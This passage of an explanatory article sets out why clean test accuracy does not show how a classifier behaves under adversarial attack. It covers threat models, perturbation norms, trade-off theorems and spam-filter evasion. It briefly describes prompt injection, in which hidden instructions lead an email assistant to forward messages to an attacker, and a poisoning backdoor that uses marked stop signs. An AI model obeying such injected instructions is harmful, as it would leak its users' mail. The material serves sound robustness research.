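# Accuracy and trustworthiness: why a good test score does not show how a model behaves under attack

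## What accuracy measures and what an attacker changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the animal in them. In machine learning, developers collect examples with the right answers instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the program until it classifies most of those examples correctly. The result is a model, which the developers test on examples they kept out of training. The share it gets right is its accuracy, which is the number people quote for most purposes.

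Adversarial machine learning studies how models behave when someone is trying to make them fail. Its central observation is that a model can classify 98% of its test images correctly and still misclassify almost any image once someone has altered it slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the model fail. Accuracy on ordinary, unattacked test inputs is called clean accuracy. A model can have high clean accuracy and still fail on adversarial inputs because the two kinds of input come from different sources.

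### What a test score estimates

Take a model that gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to an input $x$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test inputs with its right answer. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here that comes to 99%.

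The 99% accuracy on those 10,000 images is useful because it estimates the chance of a right answer on a new image from the same source. The estimate is precise. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01 / 10{,}000}$, about a tenth of a percentage point, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 98.8% to 99.2%. This effectively rules out a true accuracy of 95% on images from that source.

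But the arithmetic holds only if every input, in the test and later in use, comes independently from the same source, and that source does not depend on the model. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption. They point out that the standard evaluation methods all rely on it, including cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly split their data into training and test parts. These methods reuse data the developers already have. If later inputs come from a different source, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the original one.

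Data sources also change without an attacker, as when a camera ages or the seasons turn, and some learning methods can cope with such drift. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that these methods let the data source change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier itself. Spammers, however, adapt to the classifier. They learned to insert words that the filters associated with legitimate mail, and when the filters caught up, they found new tricks. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that the finished model gets wrong, whereas drift may produce such inputs by chance.

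An attacker can cause errors just by choosing which inputs to send. The model with 99% clean accuracy got 100 of its 10,000 test images wrong, and an attacker who finds one of them can send it a thousand times. The model's accuracy on those inputs is zero, even though the confidence interval for its clean accuracy was correct. Usually the attacker can also alter inputs, and so may be able to cause errors on the 9,900 images the model got right.

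### From the average to the worst case

Suppose the attacker may add a change $\delta$ to each input, and that the size of the change, written $\|\delta\|$, may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget. The robust accuracy at that budget is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i].$$

The minimum is 1 if the model answers correctly under every permitted change to the input, and 0 otherwise. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition in words and warns that checking every permitted change is generally computationally intractable. Testers run an attack instead, which may miss a change that works, so the figure they report is an upper bound on $\rho$.

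The formula still averages over test inputs, but it takes the worst case around each input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance.

When the budget $\varepsilon$ is zero, the attacker can change nothing, so $\rho(0)$ equals clean accuracy. A larger budget still allows every change that a smaller one does, so $\rho$ never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. The plot of $\rho$ against $\varepsilon$ is a security evaluation curve, which shows performance against attack strength. Clean accuracy is the leftmost point on this curve.

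Clean accuracy, $\rho(0)$, does not determine robust accuracy, $\rho(\varepsilon)$, at larger budgets $\varepsilon$. Let $r_i$ be the distance from the $i$-th test input to the nearest input that makes the model give a wrong answer, with $r_i = 0$ if the model already gets the original wrong. Leaving aside exact ties, $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the share of test inputs with $r_i > \varepsilon$. Clean accuracy is the share with $r_i > 0$, regardless of how large those distances are. Two models can both have 99% clean accuracy while every non-zero distance is 0.001 for one and 0.3 for the other. At a budget of 0.01, the first model has 0% robust accuracy and the second still has 99%.

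Real models also differ in this way, though less neatly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked several models trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each model, they searched for small changes that would bring its accuracy on the training images to 0%, and recorded the average distortion per pixel. This was 0.065 for a neural network with 1.54% test error, 0.086 for a model with 1.9% error built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its inputs), and 0.062 for a plain linear classifier with 7.4% error. Ranking the three models by test error does not give the same order as ranking them by the distortion required. The search was approximate, so smaller changes may exist, but the changes it found did reduce accuracy to 0%.

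Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of strength 0.1, more than the attack had needed, the network with 1.54% test error made no mistakes on the training images. Noise of strength 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them. The failures lie in what Szegedy and colleagues call low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image rarely hits. A test set misses them for the same reason, since it is also a random sample.

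Failures can be close to nearly every input and still be rare. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this mainly to the linear behaviour of neural networks, and a purely linear model shows the same effect. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, as in MNIST, the weights all have magnitude $m$, and every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{784}\,\varepsilon m = 28\,\varepsilon m$. If an attacker matches each sign to its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by $784\,\varepsilon m$, which is 28 times as far for the same change per pixel. For a colour photograph with about 150,000 pixel values, the ratio is nearly 390. Linearity may not be the whole explanation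 for deep networks, but the example shows how random changes can rarely cause failures even when an attacker can cause them with changes of the same size.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and can change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a survey of the field's first decade, describes these parts in detail. An attacker might want to get one malicious file past a detector, or to make a spam filter so unreliable that its users switch it off.

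For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's change $\delta$ by bounding its norm, a measure of its size. For example, $\delta$ might raise one pixel value by 0.1, lower another by 0.3 and leave the rest unchanged.

- The ℓ0 norm (strictly a count) is the number of changed values: 2.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes: 0.4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance: $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.09}$, about 0.32.
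- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.3.

A budget of 0.3 permits this attack under ℓ∞ but forbids it under ℓ1 and ℓ2, so a budget is meaningless without its norm. ℓ∞ is the most common norm in the image literature. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, about four of the 255 brightness increments in a digital image. Each step of their attack moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The median image needed three steps.

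Other kinds of input need other limits. A spammer can change only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, put online in 2017) covers malware in PDF files, where the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. For language models, distance may be the wrong idea altogether, because the number of characters an attacker uses hardly matters in an attack such as prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe this attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. An assistant built into an email program might then forward messages to the attacker.

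An attacker's change to an input does not have to be small. Biggio and Roli regard the belief that it must be as the main misconception about evasion, and trace it to early work on images, which aimed to study how unstable neural networks are. Biggio, Corona and colleagues assume that a sensible attacker will push an input well past the point where the model's answer changes, because the defender could catch a borderline case by shifting the threshold a little.

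The timing of the attack also matters. Evasion changes the inputs to a trained model, as when a spammer adds innocent words to an email. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for example by adding pictures of stop signs that bear a small mark and are labelled as speed limit signs, and later putting the mark on a real stop sign. The formula for $\rho(\varepsilon)$ covers only evasion. For poisoning, the measure of attack strength would be something like the number of planted examples.

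In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, for example because its developer has published the parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as with a model behind a paid web service. In intermediate cases, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, develops an attack against it and tries that attack on the real target. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. Biggio and Roli point out that no attacker is wholly ignorant, since anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals.

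A system is trustworthy if relying on it is justified under the conditions it will meet, including attacks. This depends on resistance to attack, but also on safety, privacy, fairness and other properties that NIST lists, so neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy is the same as trustworthiness. A face recognition system might withstand every altered photograph and still leak the pictures it was trained on, or fail more often for one group of people than for another.

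### How the subject developed

Biggio and Roli trace the field to work on spam in 2004, and object to histories that start it in 2014. In the 2004 work, Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game in which the spammer edits a message to get it through with the least effort, and they assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. *Adversarial Learning*, by Lowd and Meek, soon called that assumption unrealistic and showed how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to defeat it. Some researchers then hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported a detector for malicious PDF files against which their most aggressive evasion worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they credited its nonlinearity. But that evasion method was suited to linear models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov,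 easily evaded nonlinear detectors by following the gradient of the model's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial images. They had set out to interpret neural networks, and had expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the picture. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues supplied a fast way to produce such images, and interest in the topic grew rapidly.

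### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that accuracy and robustness diverge may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The weakest claim is that high clean accuracy does not imply high robust accuracy. The MNIST networks of 2013 establish this, because one counterexample is enough.

A stronger claim is that accuracy and robustness trade off. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, and that systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate. In the earliest experiments, however, training on adversarial images improved accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the training data of a small MNIST network and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of that size with ordinary regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with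 a more careful method. Goodfellow and colleagues also lowered a network's error on clean test data by training it on adversarial images. Any trade-off therefore depends on the task and the method.

The strongest claim is that vulnerability is unavoidable. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical results which imply that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions. These results leave open whether such systems are possible with those assumptions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a narrower claim in its title, about most networks of one family rather than all possible models.

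The weakest claim, that clean accuracy does not show robust accuracy, does not depend on the other two. If someone found a training method that gave 99% clean and 99% robust accuracy at a generous budget, the claims of a trade-off and of unavoidability would both be false for that task. But a buyer who knew only that a model had 99% clean accuracy still could not tell whether its developer had used the method.

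## What can be proved about accuracy and robustness

The MNIST experiments of 2013 found accurate networks that were fragile. But experiments cover only models that someone has trained, so they cannot rule out a better network that is both accurate and robust. A proof can cover every possible model, but it requires an exact description of the data source, and nobody has one for photographs or emails. The proofs therefore concern invented data sources, and most of the disagreement is over how closely real data resemble them.

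### Two rules for one task

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines a data distribution simple enough to analyze by hand. Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of features. The first feature is strong and equals the label with a fixed probability, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. The remaining features are weak. Suppose there are 900 of them, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and variance 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

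One rule averages the weak features and predicts the sign of the average. Averaging 900 such features cancels most of the noise, leaving a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of 1/30. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. This gives the rule a clean accuracy of $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Another rule uses only the strong feature as its prediction and is right 95% of the time.

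Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, an ℓ∞ budget. The best attack on the averaging rule pushes each weak feature the full distance away from the label. This moves the average by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side and leaves the noise as it was, so the robust accuracy is

$$\rho_{\text{avg}}(\varepsilon) = \Phi\big(30\,(0.1 - \varepsilon)\big) = \Phi(3 - 30\varepsilon).$$

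The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget $\varepsilon$ below 1 cannot change its sign. The rule that relies on this feature keeps its 95% accuracy until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.

| Budget ε | Averaging rule | Strong-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 99.2% | 95% |
| 0.045 | 95.1% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 95% |

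These two security evaluation curves cross near $\varepsilon = 0.045$. The averaging rule's clean accuracy is nearly five percentage points higher, so a developer who compares the rules on clean accuracy would choose it, even though it is the worse rule against any attacker with a budget above the crossing point. Testing with random noise would not reveal the mistake, because the averaging rule is still about 99.8% accurate under random shifts of 0.2.

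Ordinary training also favours the fragile rule. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a standard method for learning linear classifiers, using a version of the task in which the weak features are slightly more informative. The classifier reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training. Training it against the attacker makes it rely on the strong feature, and it then reaches 95% on both measures.

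### A cap that applies to every classifier

The most accurate rule possible for this source combines the two rules, weighting each feature by the evidence it provides, but it does not keep the advantages of both. Its clean accuracy is about 99.95%, but its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is about 0.6%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other combination escapes the problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature equals the label, at least one half and below 1, and let $\eta$ be the size of the mean of each weak feature. If the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least $2\eta$, then any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

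$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the strong-feature rule reaches.

The proof considers an attacker who subtracts $0.2y$ from every weak feature, which changes each one's mean from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. The weak features then have the distribution they would have if the label were the opposite one, while the strong feature is unchanged. In ordinary data, the strong feature conflicts with the class of the weak features in 5% of inputs, and in those inputs the weak features' class is correct. Under attack, the two conflict in 95% of inputs, and the class given by the strong feature is correct. Ordinary and attacked conflicts have the same distribution, so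 no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs. Its accuracy under attack is highest if all of these errors fall on conflicting inputs, because those are the errors that become right answers under attack. Conflicting inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, so the classifier can get a fifth of them wrong. Under attack, they make up 95% of the data and that fifth becomes correct, so accuracy is at most 19%.

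This argument does not depend on the type of model, the training method or the number of examples, so unlimited data would not help. The budget condition matters because a smaller shift leaves some difference between the two cases. The argument also requires the strong feature to be imperfect, because if it always equalled the label, a classifier could rely on it alone and have 100% clean and robust accuracy.

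### Are real classes far enough apart?

An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make the weak features of one class indistinguishable from those of the other. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) object in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that attacks on images do not work this way. Researchers usually choose budgets so small that people do not notice the change, so a person's answer stays the same. A person is therefore a classifier whose accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

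Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument. People score lower than machine learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. A model restricted to the features people use might lose that advantage. Even so, a classifier can be as accurate and as robust as a person, and any unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness begins only above that level.

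Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to settle the matter by measuring how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs of animals). They searched each dataset for the closest pairs of images from different classes, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1.

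| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, every distance is more than twice the usual budget. Yang and colleagues then proved that such a gap makes it possible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, provided the gap holds for all possible inputs and not just those in a dataset. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every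 other. The classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at any budget below $r$.

The theorem is sound, but separation in the datasets does not guarantee that all possible images from the underlying source are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. In high dimensions this is weak evidence. Two independent inputs from the invented source with 900 weak features differ in each weak feature by a random amount, typically about 1.4, and at least one of the 900 differences is almost always large. If we drew 60,000 inputs from that source, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 2 apart, ten times the attacker's budget of 0.2. By that ratio the source looks better separated than MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, yet no classifier for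 it is both highly accurate and robust.

The human example is therefore the better argument against a built-in trade-off for photographs, at least up to human accuracy, but it does not show how to train a model that is both accurate and robust. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained for robustness still lost accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers attribute this loss to the training methods, partly because the networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed that difference.

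### What limited data can explain

A robust and accurate classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from the available examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for data in which each of two classes is a spherical Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The clouds are centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry of $\theta$ is about 1 in size. The noise in each feature grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions it is much larger than the signal in any one feature.

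One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. A learner can multiply the example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability, this classifier gets at least 99% of new inputs right. Most of each weight is noise, but over many features the noise averages out and the signal adds up.

An attacker can make the noise in the weights add up too. Suppose the learner averages $n$ examples, which reduces the error in each weight to about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, leaving out constants. The signal contributes about $d$ to the classifier's score for a typical input. An attacker who shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about $\varepsilon \times d \times d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. For this to be less than $d$, the learner needs

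$$n > \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better than this one. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error of any learned classifier is nearly one half, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and about 390 for a photograph with 150,000. The theorem does not specify the constants, so these figures show how the requirement grows, not how many images a developer must collect.

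The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second source in which every feature is 1 or −1, much as nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But first rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. On MNIST, adding such a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known against moderate attacks.

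Limited data can also produce a trade-off even when the data source has none. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with three unknown numbers $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. A learner must predict $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$ for any input $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and when several solutions fit the data, it picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

Suppose that the true values are 1, 0 and 1, and that the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The learner sets $\theta_3 = 1$ and the other two to zero, so it is wrong only about $\theta_1$. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. Fitting this example requires $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, and the smallest solution sets both to 0.5. The estimate of $\theta_1$ has improved, but the estimate of $\theta_2$, which was right, is now wrong. Suppose also that the features are independent with mean zero, and that $x_2$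 has ten times the variance of $x_1$. Adding the correct example then raises the average squared error from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$, in units of the variance of $x_1$.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked versions of the training inputs, can do the same kind of damage. Raghunathan and colleagues studied a remedy called robust self-training. The developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both the original training inputs and the newly labelled ones. The extra inputs keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's where ordinary inputs are common.

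For linear regression without noise in the answers, they proved that the robust model's error on ordinary inputs is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that attacks do not increase the robust model's error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and attacks that never change the right answer. The second assumption excludes the conflicting inputs that Tsipras and colleagues' theorem relies on, so the two results do not contradict each other.

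On real photographs, the method helped but did not remove the trade-off. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from 87.3% to 91.8%, and their accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8/255 from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy but almost none under attack. But for rotations and small shifts of the whole picture, robust training slightly improved clean accuracy even without the extra images.

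Experiments have given conflicting results on how more labelled data changes the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Both findings could be right, because work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, shows that against a weak attacker the loss can first grow with more data and then shrink to nothing. Against a strong attacker, the loss remains even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues tested this pattern only in simulations.

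### Flexible classifiers and newer theory

The type of classifier may also cause a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A linear classifier can only divide the inputs with a flat boundary, and a robust solution may need a curved one. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) asked how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust when its boundary may have any shape. They compared the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean inputs, with the boundary of the classifier that has the lowest error under attack.

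For two classes, the distance between these boundaries within any bounded region is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. An earlier bound was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is about 0.997 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 784$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ would hardly have tightened it. The powers of $\varepsilon$ in the new bounds do not depend on the dimension $d$, though the constants do, and for smooth boundaries the constant typically grows in proportion to $d$.

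Morris and colleagues describe the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but that theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because the new theorem assumes that the probability density of each class varies continuously, and a strong feature that takes only the values 1 and −1 violates this assumption. The result for finite data also requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with only ten features, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples, ignoring constants.

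Adversarial training can make a less flexible model lose accuracy even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The model learns each new classification task from examples supplied with the input, which is called in-context learning. Except in one special case, adversarial training at any non-zero budget raises the clean error on data from Gaussian clouds above the minimum by a fixed amount, which more examples do not reduce. The theorem covers only linear transformers, so it does not show that full transformers lose accuracy in the same way.

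Morris and colleagues measure accuracy by the position of the boundary. The number of extra errors from moving the boundary slightly depends on how many inputs lie close to it. In high dimensions, nearly all inputs can lie close to the boundary.

### Why a few errors can be close to everything

Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each of the $d$ features is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier gets 1% of these inputs wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that the errors are farthest from the other inputs when they all lie beyond a flat cut through the space. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%, so the cut is 2.33 from the centre. Half of all inputs lie between the cut and a parallel plane through the centre, or beyond the cut, and each of these is within 2.33 of an error.

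Any other arrangement puts at least as many inputs within that distance. In general, if the errors have probability $\mu$, the share of inputs within ℓ2 distance $r$ of an error is at least

$$\Phi\big(r + \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With $\mu = 1\%$, the share is at least 50% at a distance of 2.33 and at least 99% at 4.65. The dimension does not appear in this formula, but the length of a typical input is about $\sqrt{d}$. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 55, so an attacker can turn half of all inputs into errors by changing them by about 4% of their typical length. Reducing the error rate helps slowly. Cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, from 2.33 to 4.75.

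In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks. The networks had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An error rate much above one in ten million would almost certainly have produced at least one error.

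Gilmer and colleagues still found errors by starting from random points on the inner sphere and moving along it in the direction that increased the network's error. Staying on the sphere kept the right answer the same. On average, the nearest error they found was 0.18 from the starting point. Random points on the sphere are much further apart. The closest two among 10,000 were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack on similar networks found no errors.

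They also proved a version of the Gaussian bound for the sphere. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{d}$. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this limit is about 0.10. Networks of very different sizes came close to the limit, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to a broader family of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

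The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier exists for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, and with 50 million training points it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With one million, its estimated error rate was still below one in 100 billion, but its boundary crossed a sphere along most of the 500 axes. At nearly every random point, errors along some axes cancelled errors along others, but an attacker could choose points where they did not cancel. When the researchers started the network with a perfect boundary and trained it further, its average loss improved but adversarial inputs appeared.

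*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses another method to classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. In high dimensions, two random points on the same sphere are almost always about $\sqrt{2}$ times its radius apart. The method links all points that are closer than a little over $\sqrt{2}$ times the inner sphere's radius, so points on the inner sphere are linked to one another and points on the outer sphere stay isolated. A small change to a point hardly affects these distances.

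### Does the geometry apply to photographs?

Real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution or cover a sphere evenly. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be further from the data. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST images whose average distance from the data was 6.59. An actual network with 0.7% test error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore cannot explain most of that network's fragility, since a better network could have the same clean accuracy with errors about five times as far away.

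Other theorems start from the size of the classes instead of the error rate. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) shows that if a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every input in it lies close to the class boundary, so even a classifier with no errors would change its answer after a small shift. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that this conclusion requires a limit on how dense the data can be. If the peak density of a class stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, the probability that an input is misclassified or has an adversarial version nearby approaches 1.

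That condition is doubtful for photographs. Nearly every random grid of pixels looks like noise, so pictures of cats must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images and be very dense there. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have most of its probability concentrated in a small part of the space. Photographs plausibly meet this requirement, but that does not guarantee a robust classifier, since the small regions of two classes can still lie next to each other.

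*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generative model turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image, so the images themselves need not be Gaussian. The Gaussian argument then applies to the random numbers, and smoothness ensures that a small change to them makes only a limited change to the image. This gives an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier, including a perfect one. But if a perfect classifier changes its answer, the altered image really does belong to another class, and a person should change their answer too. The smaller the limit is, the harder it is to reconcile with people's ability to recognise slightly altered photographs.

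Some theorems concern the networks rather than what the data allow. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to randomly weighted convolutional networks. Convolutional networks are a common type of image classifier. The paper also cites proofs for trained two-layer networks. These results show how easily certain architectures become fragile, but not whether another classifier would do better on the same images.

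### Which claims the proofs settle

The MNIST networks had already established the weakest claim, and the two-rule example confirms it without any uncertainty from sampling or from a weak attack.

Whether a model must give up some accuracy to be robust depends on the task. It must for the source with one strong feature, but not when the classes are far enough apart. People classify photographs without being affected by changes they do not notice, so a classifier can be robust to those changes and as accurate as people are. No proof settles whether the same is possible above human accuracy, because such a proof would need assumptions about all possible images, which nobody can check from a finite collection.

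The proofs do not show that vulnerability is unavoidable for real data. The bounds for Gaussian and spherical data require either some errors on ordinary inputs or classes that fill much of the space. Real classifiers do make errors, but the MNIST comparison shows that such a bound can be far from what limits an actual network. Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may be impractical. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and others in which finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. A developer whose model loses accuracy in robust training therefore cannot tell from the theory alone whether the cause is the task, the amount of data or the training method.

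## Measuring one system under attacks of growing strength

A developer cannot predict from theory how a particular model will behave under attack, but can measure it. For example, two small spam filters might each add up the weights of the suspicious words in a message, subtract 4.5, and flag the message if the result is above zero. Filter A gives two words a weight of 5 each and ignores the rest. Filter B gives ten words, including those two, a weight of 1 each. A spam message with all ten words scores 5.5 under both filters, and a legitimate message with none of them scores −4.5. On a test set of such messages, both filters have 100% clean accuracy.

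Suppose a spammer hides words by misspelling them. Under filter A, the message still scores 0.5 with one of the two heavy words hidden, but with both hidden it scores −4.5 and gets through. Under filter B, each hidden word lowers the score by 1, so the message still scores 0.5 after five changes and gets through after six. Filter B takes three times as many changes to beat, which the developer could not have learned from the ordinary test.

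### Why cross-validation misses the difference

Cross-validation only reuses mail that the developer has already collected. Nobody has altered any of it to beat this particular filter, so both filters would score 100% in every round. In their 2014 work on pattern classifiers, Biggio and colleagues describe what is missing by writing the messages of a class $y$ as a mixture:

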